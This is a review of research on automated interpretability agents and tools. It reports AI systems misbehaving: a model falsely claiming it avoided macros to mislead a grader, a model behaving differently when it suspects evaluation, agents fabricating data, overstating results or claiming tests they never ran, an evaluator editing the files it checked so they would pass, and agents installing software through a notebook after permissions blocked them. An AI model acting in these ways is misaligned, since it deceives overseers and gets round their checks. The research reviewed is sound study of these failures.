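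In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, automated behavioural auditing showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged the calculator to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question, and it outweighed the feature for the calculator's result.

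The team also investigated early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not, and they later found such examples in the data. This is unusually good evidence for an explanation of a production model's behaviour, because the interpretability tool led the researchers to a hypothesis they could check without it.

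A case from Claude Mythos Preview is less certain. The model had to complete a programming task without macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. According to the NLA, the model was thinking about how to mislead the grader. The false line supports that reading, but NLA descriptions can be wrong, and the model's written reasoning did not mention a grader.

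*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a more automatic use of SAE features. A program flagged training transcripts in which the activity of certain features was in the top 1% of their range. In one flagged episode, a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. The program could search far more transcripts than people could read, but it wasn't an agent, because it followed a fixed rule and ran no experiments.

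Tests of whether Opus 4.6 behaves better when it suspects an evaluation used both agents and white-box tools. The NLA found signs of this suspicion in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned it, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Researchers then weakened the model's internal representation of being evaluated during automated audits. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary that quotes the system card, reports that some misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. The audits were automated, but people chose what to change inside the model. Steering can also affect other features, which may explain some of the increase.

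Anthropic has also built an agent that designs its own experiments on behaviours that nobody implanted. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* describes a pipeline called CHIVE, which samples 30 replies to each prompt and has a language model flag anything unexpected. An investigator agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each flagged behaviour, each time editing the prompt and sampling new replies to see whether the behaviour changes. Replacing vodka with champagne was the same kind of experiment, but a person designed it.

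## 2025 and 2026: coding agents as interpretability researchers

The agents in Anthropic's CHIVE pipeline design their own experiments, but each one is an edit to a prompt. MAIA wrote code, but mostly to call functions from a small library. Other researchers have given an agent a research question and a computer with the subject model on it, and let the agent choose the method. The correct answer is usually not known in advance, so somebody has to work out whether the agent's result is right.

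### An agent in a notebook

The interpretability company Goodfire described its own use of such agents in *You and Your Research Agent* in October 2025. Goodfire distinguishes developer agents, which build software, from experimenter agents, which try to find something out. It thinks most coding agents are better suited to building software because they have far more examples of good software to learn from than of good experiments.

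Goodfire's experimenter agent, Scribe, works in a Jupyter notebook, a document made of separate blocks of code that share one memory. The agent loads the subject model once and then runs one block after another on it. An agent that writes ordinary scripts has to reload the model for each run, so recovering from a trivial error can take several minutes. Goodfire also found that such agents leave behind many nearly identical files. A notebook keeps the code, results and notes together, which makes them easier for a person to check.

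Scribe gets back the output of each block, including images. It needs the images because many results in this field are plots or pictures. An agent trying to make an image generator draw smiles, for example, has to look at the faces to know whether they are smiling or just distorted.

In one task, Scribe worked from a short description of the method. It compared the activations of the image generator Flux for smiling and frowning faces, took the difference as a "smile" direction, and added it to the activations while Flux made new images. In another test, on a vision transformer that had memorised some of its training data, Scribe found an eigenvector (a direction that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning) that could guide weight pruning to reduce the memorisation. Scribe also located neurons that GPT-2 uses to recite the digits of pi.

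The most open-ended task used Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Scribe got the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, an SAE for Evo 2, and an instruction to find interesting features. One feature it found responds to genes for ribosomal RNA, a part of the cell's protein-making machinery. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported the same feature in the Evo 2 preprint, so this result has better support than the others.

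Goodfire chose these examples, and they don't show how often Scribe succeeds. The company also has a commercial interest in research agents. It now charges $1,000 a month for the research platform it built for its own use, according to *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Goodfire's chief technology officer.

Notebook access also creates a security problem. Goodfire saw agents try to install software, get blocked by permissions, and then install it through the notebook.

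### How research agents go wrong

A developer agent can check its program by running tests, but a research agent has to judge for itself whether to accept a negative result and whether a positive one is too good to be true. Goodfire found that agents tend to be too optimistic, and describes three forms of this optimism.

The first is taking shortcuts. An agent that couldn't download a dataset might make up data with the trend it expected and plot that. Some shortcuts are harder to notice. In *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026), an agent built on Scribe carried out 20 interpretability projects. In one, on how a model predicts acronyms, it reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for its circuit without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72, so the shortcut made the circuit look worse, but a reader of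 the report couldn't have known this.

Agents also read too much into weak results. Goodfire's example is an agent that calls an F1 score of 0.5 a "meaningful signal". F1 combines precision P (the share of the agent's positive answers that are right) and recall R (the share of real positives it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If half the cases are positive, tossing a coin gives precision and recall of 0.5, and so an F1 of 0.5. Answering "yes" every time gives an F1 of 0.67. One of the 20 projects had a similar problem. The agent identified a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.

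The third form is declaring success too early, which Goodfire calls "eureka"-ing. For example, an agent gets 100% accuracy because of a bug and reports a breakthrough. The clearest case from Bai and colleagues involves sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". A well-known study had already found the circuit for this task. When the agent tested its own version of the circuit, it retained −4.2% of the full model's performance, while a good circuit would retain close to 100%. The agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. The team suspects that the agent was repeating what it remembered of the published work.

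Agents sometimes claim to have validated a result without testing it. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chenhao Tan, 2025) describes an agent whose validation code ran no experiment on the model and only checked whether a component was on the agent's starting list. Other agents claimed ablations that their code didn't contain. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), a blog post on the same project, attributes this to agents knowing words like "ablation" and "patching" without knowing what the procedures involve.

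Goodfire's main remedy is a second agent that criticises the first agent's work, during the run or afterwards. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code written by Claude Sonnet 4. The company also recommends giving several agents the same open-ended question. Agreement between them counts as replication, and even if they disagree, only one of them needs to find something useful.

The second part of that argument needs some care. Suppose 20 agents study an effect that doesn't exist, and each has a 5% chance of finding it anyway. The chance of at least one false discovery is

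1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Running more agents therefore increases the need for checking. Agreement between agents with the same backbone model is weaker evidence than agreement between independent laboratories, because the agents may make the same mistakes.

### Rerunning the research

In his November 2025 talk, Chenhao Tan argued that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. He calls mechanistic interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, good software already exists, and agents can test many claims by intervening on the model. Ordinary coding agents can already look for a circuit when asked. But someone still has to check the result, so Tan thinks automation won't advance the field unless part of the evaluation is automated too.

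Checking an agent's work is easier when a benchmark measures success directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduce problems such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers on public safety benchmarks. There is no comparable benchmark for checking whether a new explanation of a circuit is true.

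MechEvalAgent, which Bai, Tan and their colleagues presented in full in February 2026, tries to automate the checking. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and works through a three-part checklist. It checks coherence by comparing the research plan with the code, and the results with the conclusions. It checks reproducibility by running the code, then having a fresh session repeat the experiment from the plan and code. That session doesn't see the report, because an agent that knows the expected number might find a way to produce it. Another agent compares the two sets of results, which have to agree to within 5%. To check generalisability, MechEvalAgent gets up to three attempts to find a new model or new data on which the finding also holds.

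The team tested it on 30 projects, of which 20 came from the agent and ten were repositories from human researchers. Half of the agent's projects were replications and half were open-ended questions. Three of the paper's authors reviewed the projects using the same checklist, with one reviewer per project.

MechEvalAgent agreed with the human reviewers more than 80% of the time. It caught 67 of the 87 problems they found and flagged 51 that they missed. It usually reviewed an agent's project in less than half an hour and a human's in about an hour, whereas people took 2.2 hours on average.

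Some of the 51 further issues are more convincing than others. The biggest source of disagreement was whether repeated code counts as redundant, which has little bearing on whether a finding is true. The team also ran each evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if any run failed it, which catches more problems but raises more false alarms. But the reviewers rated MechEvalAgent's reasons above 4.7 out of 5, and some issues are clearly real, such as the correlation computed on 20 examples.

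Agreement with the reviewers fell sharply, to about 45%, when the evaluator could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. In one project, a reviewer criticised the agent for switching to a different version of GPT-2 without justification. MechEvalAgent found that the code switched only if the first model failed to load.

People still caught 20 problems that MechEvalAgent missed. In a project on multilingual instructions, for instance, the research agent reported a neuron's effect as +0.13. A reviewer noticed that this number came from a single translation task rather than the average over all tasks.

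More than 90% of the agent's projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but a block of code that crashed counted as a failure even if the agent fixed the error in the next block. Human repositories had similar problems and passed 79% of all checks, compared with about 75% for the agent's projects. The difference was much larger on the check for error bars or significance tests, which 60% of the human repositories passed and none of the agent's 20 projects did.

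The evaluator was also sometimes too optimistic. Early versions sometimes edited the files they were checking to make them pass, so the team had to restrict their access. Tan acknowledged in his talk that nobody yet knows how to evaluate an agent like MechEvalAgent.

### Newer backbone models

Goodfire expected many of these failures to disappear as models improved. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that some have not. The benchmark gave ten agents the narrower task of finding the SAE feature that best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text or job postings. The agents studied Google's Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with 131,072 features each. They wrote their own test texts and saw which features activated on them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna worked in OpenAI's Codex, and the rest worked in the coding tool Cursor.

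The benchmark compares each agent's choice with a reference feature that experts had selected. The rank score is

100 × 2r_expert / (r_agent + r_expert),

where r is the feature's average position when all features are ordered by how strongly they activate on texts that express the concept. Selectivity measures how well the feature separates those texts from similar ones, such as English texts about Portuguese. Steering measures how much more of the concept appears in the model's replies when the researchers add the feature's direction. The scores are averages over 20 concepts and three runs.

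| Backbone model | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 | 62.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 | 59.6 |
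| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 | 54.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The agents nearly matched the experts on selectivity but did much worse on steering. Tan, He and colleagues take this to mean that agents struggle to find features with a causal effect. But the agents could measure only activations during their search, so they couldn't test whether a feature worked for steering before submitting it. Some of the expert features also came from public collections chosen for steering. An agent that could run steering experiments might well do better.

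The rank score can also be low for a good feature. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol picked a feature that separated the texts perfectly and scored 88.8 on steering, slightly above the expert feature's 85.0. Sol's feature got only 4 points for rank because it activated less strongly than many other features.

The individual investigations reveal more about the agents' reasoning. Claude Opus 5 handled the concept "cat" well. One candidate feature had an activation of 32.9 on sentences about cats, so Opus 5 tested it on unrelated phrases containing the letters "cat". It rejected the feature after activations reached 44.0 on "Copycat killer" and 24.5 on "Catalytic converter".

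But the same model chose a bad feature for Portuguese. It wrote the same sentence about going to the bakery in Portuguese, Spanish and English, which was a sensible test, but then submitted a feature that activated more strongly on the English version (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake with clinical symptoms. Its feature reached 70.3 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, and it dismissed this as negligible in its report. Both models are much stronger than GPT-4, which had also designed a good experiment and misread the numbers three years earlier in FIND.

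More testing didn't always lead to better answers. Kimi K3 wrote 39 test texts per investigation on average and ranked first, while Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 83 and ranked sixth.

### Supplying the methods

If agents know the names of methods but not how to use them, one solution is to supply the instructions, as *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) does. The system has separate agents for proposing hypotheses, running experiments, verifying the results and deciding what to revise. It can use a library of 32 interpretability methods, each with working code and notes on how it tends to fail, and search a database of about 13,000 studies. In the case studies, these agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.4 provided an independent review.

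The team gave Mechanist the main claims of 16 interpretability papers, without the papers or their code, and had it design experiments to test them. Three human experts scored its work between 83% and 92% on data use, design, execution and analysis. These scores were about 9% to 13% higher than those of Claude Code running on Opus 4.8. In one experiment, Claude Code replaced the required steering method with a different one. It also used a fixed steering strength, whereas Mechanist chose the strength using separate data.

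In its most detailed case study, Mechanist studied how models keep facts apart from other people's beliefs. For example, a model might be told that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, then asked either where the final is (New Jersey) or where James thinks it is. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, Mechanist ablated one attention head, and accuracy on questions about James's belief fell from 0.86 to 0.34. Ablating three other heads reduced accuracy on the factual questions from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on the belief questions to 1.00. Ablating random heads had little effect.

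Wang and colleagues call these belief heads and present the result as a theory of how models handle belief. The ablations show that the heads matter, but a simpler explanation also fits. The first head might copy whatever place the prompt mentions, and the other three might suppress copying. "Los Angeles" is the right answer to the belief question and the wrong answer to the factual one, so copying would produce the same pattern. A prompt that mentions Los Angeles but no one's belief about the final could help distinguish the two explanations.

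Another case study found that a model could become less safe by training on an unsafe model's laboratory advice, even when a filter had judged that advice safe. The trained model gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 18.3% after training on an ordinary model's advice. In the standard version of this experiment, the unsafe model and the model trained on its advice must start from the same base. According to the paper's main text, both started from Qwen3.5-9B, but its appendix lists the unsafe model as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MechEvalAgent is meant to catch discrepancies like this by comparing a report with its code.

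Mechanist also used some of its findings to steer Evo 2. It used an existing feature label to find a direction in the model associated with alpha helices, a common spiral shape in proteins. Steering with this direction raised the proteins' predicted helix content from 43.8% to 56.6%, while steering with a random feature gave 43.2%. The team recommends that people still set the research goals and the criteria for success.

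### Agents that repair what they find

Mechanist's steering lasts only while the model is generating output. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, January 2026) proposes an agent that would change the subject model permanently at a user's request. The paper, from the University of Oxford, is a research agenda rather than a finished system. Its eight research questions range from forming a hypothesis about an error to repairing the error and checking for side effects.

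In the main example, a doctor asks an AI system why it recommended against surgery. The agent investigates and reports, in ordinary medical language, which factors were involved. If hair colour is one of them, the doctor can say that it shouldn't matter. The agent then decides which part of the model to change and how, makes the change, and tests the result. Barez would judge the explanations by whether they help experts catch errors, not by whether they make experts trust the system.

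The agent would also have to design experiments that separate similar hypotheses. A neuron that activates for a 72-year-old patient might respond to age or to medical risk in general. The agent could compare the neuron's activation for a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few. If it guessed wrong and removed a risk neuron to fix an age bias, the model would become worse at assessing risk.

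One proposed repair uses a second model, trained to answer questions about the first model's activations. The agent would adjust the first model's weights until the second model answered "no" when asked whether hair colour affected the decision. It would then ask the second model again, on test cases, to confirm the repair. That check is partly circular, because the adjustment might change what the second model can detect without removing the influence of hair colour. A more direct test would be to change the hair colour in a patient's record and see whether the recommendation changes.

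Barez acknowledges that permanent changes can compound and plans to monitor their side effects. The doctor's correction could also be wrong, and a successful repair would then apply the mistake to later patients.

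## From late 2025: agents that explain features of language models

Mechanist could steer Evo 2 towards alpha helices because somebody had already labelled a suitable feature. Most such labels come from one-shot pipelines. From late 2025, several teams built agents that test their labels by experiment. These experiments are easier with text than with images. An agent that needs a sentence containing "won't" can write one, whereas MAIA's experiments sometimes failed because the image generator drew the wrong thing.

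*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) describes an agent that refines its explanations through experiments. It raises the possibility that features that people and one-shot pipelines have both failed to explain may look unexplainable only because nobody has followed up on the first guess.

### SAGE: a test for every hypothesis

In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that considers several explanations of a feature at once. GPT-5 fills all four roles in the agent. An explainer reads the feature's ten strongest exemplars, which come from Neuronpedia, a public website with labels and exemplars for the features of many SAEs. The explainer then writes a list of hypotheses. Each has to be specific enough to test, and at least one has to concern text that should not activate the feature.

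A designer then writes a text for each hypothesis that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right. The software runs the text through the subject model and returns the activation. An analyzer reads the result and chooses one of four outcomes:

- **Accept:** the text activated the feature strongly, as predicted.
- **Refine:** the prediction was partly right, so SAGE rewrites the hypothesis and tests it again.
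- **Refute:** the activation contradicted the prediction. SAGE keeps the hypothesis for now and writes a different text to find out why.
- **Reject:** repeated tests have failed, so SAGE drops the hypothesis.

The loop ends when SAGE has accepted or rejected every hypothesis or has run out of turns. A reviewer then checks the evidence and can ask for a few more tests. The final explanation may combine several accepted hypotheses, which lets SAGE describe a polysemantic feature.

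One feature in layer 23 of Qwen3-4b, a small open model, had the Neuronpedia label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tried sentences with "won't" and "don't", and the feature's activation was zero. The feature did activate on the "'t" in "can't", so SAGE narrowed the label to the ending of "can't".

Another feature had a label about locks in multithreaded code, where a lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. SAGE confirmed that the feature responded to such code in Python, C++ and Java. It then tried "He turned the lock on the door", which did not activate the feature, and added this limit to the label. But the extra precision can make labels hard to read, as in one that begins "m-final subword detector" and goes on to rank pairs of letters.

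### Generative and predictive accuracy

Han and colleagues scored the labels in two ways. For generative accuracy, a language model sees only the label and writes N new sentences. If M is the highest activation among the ten exemplars, then

generative accuracy = (sentences with a peak activation above 0.5M) / N.

Like the score in OpenAI's neuron study, predictive accuracy is the average correlation between predicted and true activations, here on texts that the explainer hasn't seen.

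The table compares SAGE with one-shot labels from Neuronpedia's pipeline. GPT-5 wrote the labels in both cases, from the same source of exemplars.

| Subject model | Layer | Generative: one-shot | Generative: SAGE | Predictive: one-shot | Predictive: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 7 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 11 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
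| GPT-OSS-20b | 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4b | 3 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4b | 7 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4b | 11 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4b | 23 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

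SAGE raised generative accuracy in every row, from 0.30 to 0.59 on average. Predictive accuracy rose much less, from 0.64 to 0.71, and did not change at layer 11 of Qwen3-4b.

The "can't" feature suggests why. A model given the label "negative contractions" will write sentences with "isn't", "won't" and "didn't". Most of these don't activate the feature, so generative accuracy is low. Predictive accuracy, however, is measured on texts from groups on which the feature had high, medium or low activation. Many of these texts probably contain "can't", and the broad label predicts the feature's activation on those quite well.

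Generative accuracy doesn't penalize labels that are too narrow. If a feature responded to both "can't" and "cannot", the label "can't" would still get a perfect score. The measure also resembles SAGE's own loop, which accepts a hypothesis when a text written from it activates the feature, so it is unsurprising that SAGE has some advantage on it.

Each row covers only ten randomly chosen features, or 120 across the table, so a result such as the rise from 0.12 to 0.67 at layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b could be quite different with another ten. The direction of the effect is much more certain, because SAGE scored higher in all twelve rows. That would happen only about once in 4,000 times if each row were equally likely to favour either method.

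The number of starting hypotheses made little difference. Predictive accuracy was 0.648 with five, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen. (The paper gives the default as four in one place and ten in another.)

A stronger model can improve labels without running any experiments. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the generative accuracy of Neuronpedia labels for Gemma 2 9B. At one layer, the default labels, written by the small model GPT-4o mini, scored 21%, while one-shot labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 39% and 40%. Comparing an agent with the default labels would therefore exaggerate the value of experimenting. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by using GPT-5 on both sides of their comparison.

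He and colleagues also moved the experiments into training. Their explainer is a language model that receives the feature's direction in its activations and writes a label. For each training feature, it proposes several labels, and another model writes texts based on each one. Training teaches the explainer to imitate the label whose texts activate the feature most and to avoid a weaker one. The trained explainer scored 46% at the same layer and needs only one pass per feature. SAGE uses about 26,500 tokens per turn, so even one turn per feature would take about 3.5 billion tokens for an SAE with 131,072 features.

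Experiments don't always improve the scores. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an agent with several tools only matched a one-shot pipeline.

### InterpAgent: finding the features first

SAGE needs someone to choose a feature for it to explain. A user who wants to know how a model represents Spanish, or requests for dangerous information, usually doesn't know which of thousands of features to look at. InterpAgent, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (May 2026), starts from the user's question. One sub-agent, FeatureFinder, searches for relevant features, and another, FeatureExplainer, labels them.

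FeatureFinder needs prompts that are already in groups, such as 500 in Spanish and 500 in each of several other languages. It then works in five steps:

1. It runs every prompt through the subject model and records the activation of every feature, rescaled so that a few very large values don't dominate.
2. It links each prompt to the 15 prompts with the most similar activations and looks for clusters in the resulting network.
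3. For each group and feature, it runs a statistical test of whether the activations are higher inside the group than outside.
4. It keeps features with a p-value below 0.001, after correcting for the large number of tests, and an effect size above 0.3. The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. A third threshold concerns the ratio between the activations.
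5. A language model judges which of the remaining features are specific to the concept.

The last step removes nearly all the candidates. For five language families in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, the statistics produced 8,353 candidates, and the language model kept 69. For the Semitic languages, it kept 6 of 3,394. The result therefore depends heavily on one model's judgement of what counts as specific.

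The clusters matched the languages only loosely. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.315 with 500 prompts per language, compared with 0.118 for a standard clustering method. In a run with 200 prompts per language, the score was 0.024, and FeatureFinder divided 17 languages into 271 clusters. The poor match matters less when the user has already labelled the groups, but it suggests that the method is far from discovering concepts without labels.

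FeatureFinder also searched for features related to mathematics, Python code and harmful content. It found three mathematical features and three coding features in layer 0, and fewer in layer 8. For harmful content, it found none in layer 0, one in layer 8 and three in layer 11. This fits the common view that early layers mostly represent the surface of the text, although there are too few features to establish a trend. The features activated more on their own category than on random prompts, which is expected because FeatureFinder selected them for that difference.

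Comparing hundreds of prompts probably avoids some mistakes that agents make when they search with a few texts of their own. In the SAE benchmark by Tan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna each chose a feature for Portuguese that did not activate on an ordinary Portuguese passage about rain but did activate on an English warranty statement.

But the best feature depends on its purpose, so more data doesn't determine which one to choose. When the agents in this benchmark looked for a real-estate feature, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 rejected a candidate that also activated on some adverts for other things, while Kimi K3 accepted it. The broader feature was better at steering the subject model towards real estate, but it made more of the replies degenerate (52.5%, up from 32.5%).

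### Refining a label with contrasting prompts

FeatureExplainer starts with a one-shot label. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then records the activations. It scores the label on seven measures. Two compare the activations of the two sets of prompts. The others include how well a language model can use the label to tell activating texts from inactive ones, and the model's rating of how well the label fits the exemplars. The agent looks at the label's weakest scores, revises the label and repeats the process. FeatureExplainer selects the label with the best average rank over the seven measures.

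In the main experiment, the agent made up to four revisions per feature. One of the revisions beat the original label for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the backbone model, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. The paper concludes that refinement consistently beats one-shot labelling.

These results are much weaker than they look, because each original label was compared with four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. Gemini and Claude were close to that rate, and GPT-4o mini was below it. At layer 13, where GPT-4o mini labelled 1,500 features, the original came first 39% of the time, while no single round of revision came first more than 18% of the time. Revisions of the same label tend to resemble each other, so the true chance level may be somewhat lower than 80%. Comparing the original with only the last revision,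 or giving the one-shot method five attempts, would be more informative.

In individual cases, a revision can correct a real mistake. One feature's original label described expressions of knowledge in discussions of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responded to informal French. Prompts written for the best revised label activated the feature far more than the controls did (d = 2.53), while prompts for the original label activated it no more than the controls did (d = 0).

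The same case shows how noisy the scores are. Another revision, worded almost the same as the winner, had an effect size of −0.72, meaning that the prompts intended to activate the feature activated it less than the controls did. Labels this similar should score about the same, so the difference probably comes from which prompts the agent happened to write. All four revisions also kept the original label's reference to technology. Testing a French conversation about cooking would help show whether that reference belongs in the label.

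When several labels score about equally well, the agent reports them all and flags the feature as polysemantic. For one feature, the candidates were "coding snippets and equations" and terms from medical research.

### Interventions and neurons without an SAE

InterpAgent can also steer the subject model to check whether a feature affects its output, although the result doesn't count towards the ranking. One feature seemed to represent Spanish language and culture. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B continued "Hello, my name is" with Michael, a student at the University of Iowa. With the feature's direction added, it wrote about Carlos, who was going to study at the University of Costa Rica. The same direction also worked in the version of the model trained to follow instructions, changing the country it recommended for a holiday from Italy to "España".

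In a safety example, the user asked for features related to explosives. FeatureFinder compared sensitive prompts with harmless ones, and the agent then subtracted the direction of the top feature while the model replied. The model became less likely to refuse a sensitive request, but it still answered harmless questions normally and refused an unrelated illegal request. The paper presents this as evidence that the feature contributes to refusal. However, the feature might instead represent the dangerous topic, in which case subtracting it would stop the model from recognising what the user is asking for. This would also explain why the model still refused the unrelated request. The demonstration covers only a few prompts, and the paper omits the feature's number to prevent misuse.

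FeatureFinder doesn't need an SAE. The team also ran it on individual neurons in a small model of Python code whose weights are mostly zero, which tends to make its neurons easier to interpret. Researchers had earlier spent about a day finding four neurons that this model uses to close quotation marks. FeatureFinder found two of them in under two minutes. It missed the third because that neuron responds to both single and double quotes, so it doesn't distinguish between the prompt groups. It missed the fourth because that neuron works on a quantity FeatureFinder didn't measure. FeatureFinder also had an advantage over the researchers, because its 16 groups of prompts already included single-quoted and double-quoted strings.

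Refining a label takes 13 calls to the backbone model instead of one, and 176 seconds instead of seven. With GPT-4o mini, this costs $0.006 per feature, about 34 times as much as a one-shot label. The team estimates it would cost about $0.12 with GPT-5.4.

### DAFI: from what activates a feature to what it does

SAGE and InterpAgent label a feature mainly by what activates it, which doesn't explain how the feature affects the output. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAFI, an agent that writes three linked hypotheses for each feature. The first describes what activates the feature, the second describes what it promotes in the output, and the third explains how the two are related. In the paper's example, a feature activates on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", so the third hypothesis would be that mentions of cats push the model towards affectionate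 language.

Each hypothesis has its own score. For the input, a language model writes prompts that fit the hypothesis and others that fall just outside it. If A is the share of the first kind that activate the feature and B is the share of the second kind that don't, the input score is

2AB / (A + B).

The B term detects labels that are too narrow, which generative accuracy does not. If a feature responds to "can't" and "cannot" but the label mentions only "can't", a prompt with "cannot" will activate the feature even though the label implies it shouldn't. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) had earlier used near misses to challenge overly broad labels.

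For the output, DAFI amplifies the feature and measures how much the model's score for each possible next token changes. The output score is

(increases that fit the hypothesis − decreases that fit it) / all increases,

counting only the 30 largest changes in each direction. Suppose the score for "cute" rises by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "bank" by 1, while "fierce" falls by 1. The hypothesis "affectionate words" scores 5/6, or 0.83. "Words that describe animals" also covers "fierce", so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. An earlier version of the score ignored the decreases, and very broad hypotheses could get high marks.

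For the third hypothesis, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports the proposed relation. A feature passes overall if A and B are both at least 0.8, the output score is at least 0.5, and this rating is at least 4.

### How DAFI chooses its experiments

The backbone model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes a first version of all three hypotheses and then has up to ten rounds to improve them. It repeats only the part that failed. If the input prompts don't activate the feature, it narrows the first hypothesis to the words that do. If the output score is low, it can look at more tokens or use different prompts for the intervention. If the relation is unclear, it considers whether the existing evidence supports a different one, and runs a new intervention only if the evidence doesn't.

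DAFI amplifies a feature in text that already activates it, by default at the token with the highest activation. This makes the result more relevant to what the feature normally does than steering on an unrelated prompt would. The agent can also change the text, the position or the strength. For one feature, the agent's first explanation mixed up adding something with supplements and extras. After five rounds, the agent had narrowed it to words for adding in several languages, such as "added" and "append", and the feature passed on all three scores.

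The agent can also look for activating words without a large dataset. It puts each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary into a short template and measures the feature's activation. One feature did not respond to any token on its own, but when the agent put "Despite" in front, 39 tokens activated it, including "flawless" and "soundness". Another feature's exemplars mostly showed the English word "the", but the agent found by scanning the vocabulary that the feature also responded to Italian forms such as "nel" and "nella", which mean "in the".

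Labels that started from these scans reached an input score of 88.5%, compared with 91.4% for labels that started from Neuronpedia's exemplars. For a single feature, scanning processes about 0.6 million tokens instead of 4.7 million. For 100 features, however, the scans processed 86% more tokens than one pass over the dataset, because the agent sometimes requested extra scans for individual features.

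### Learning from earlier features

When a repair succeeds, DAFI saves a description of the problem and the solution. It turns recurring patterns into general advice, called skills, and consults these when it studies later features. To test this, Liu and colleagues let the agent interpret 120 features and repeatedly measured its performance on 50 others. Without skills, it passed 58% of the 50. After 120 features, it passed 92%, and the average number of rounds had fallen from 4.0 to 2.4. Most of the improvement came from the first 20 features.

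The skills also helped on a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a different kind of SAE. The input score rose from 75.3% to 80.5% and the output score from 41.7% to 49.0%. The agent also used 14.5% fewer tokens. The gains were smaller than on the original model, so some of the skills were probably specific to that model.

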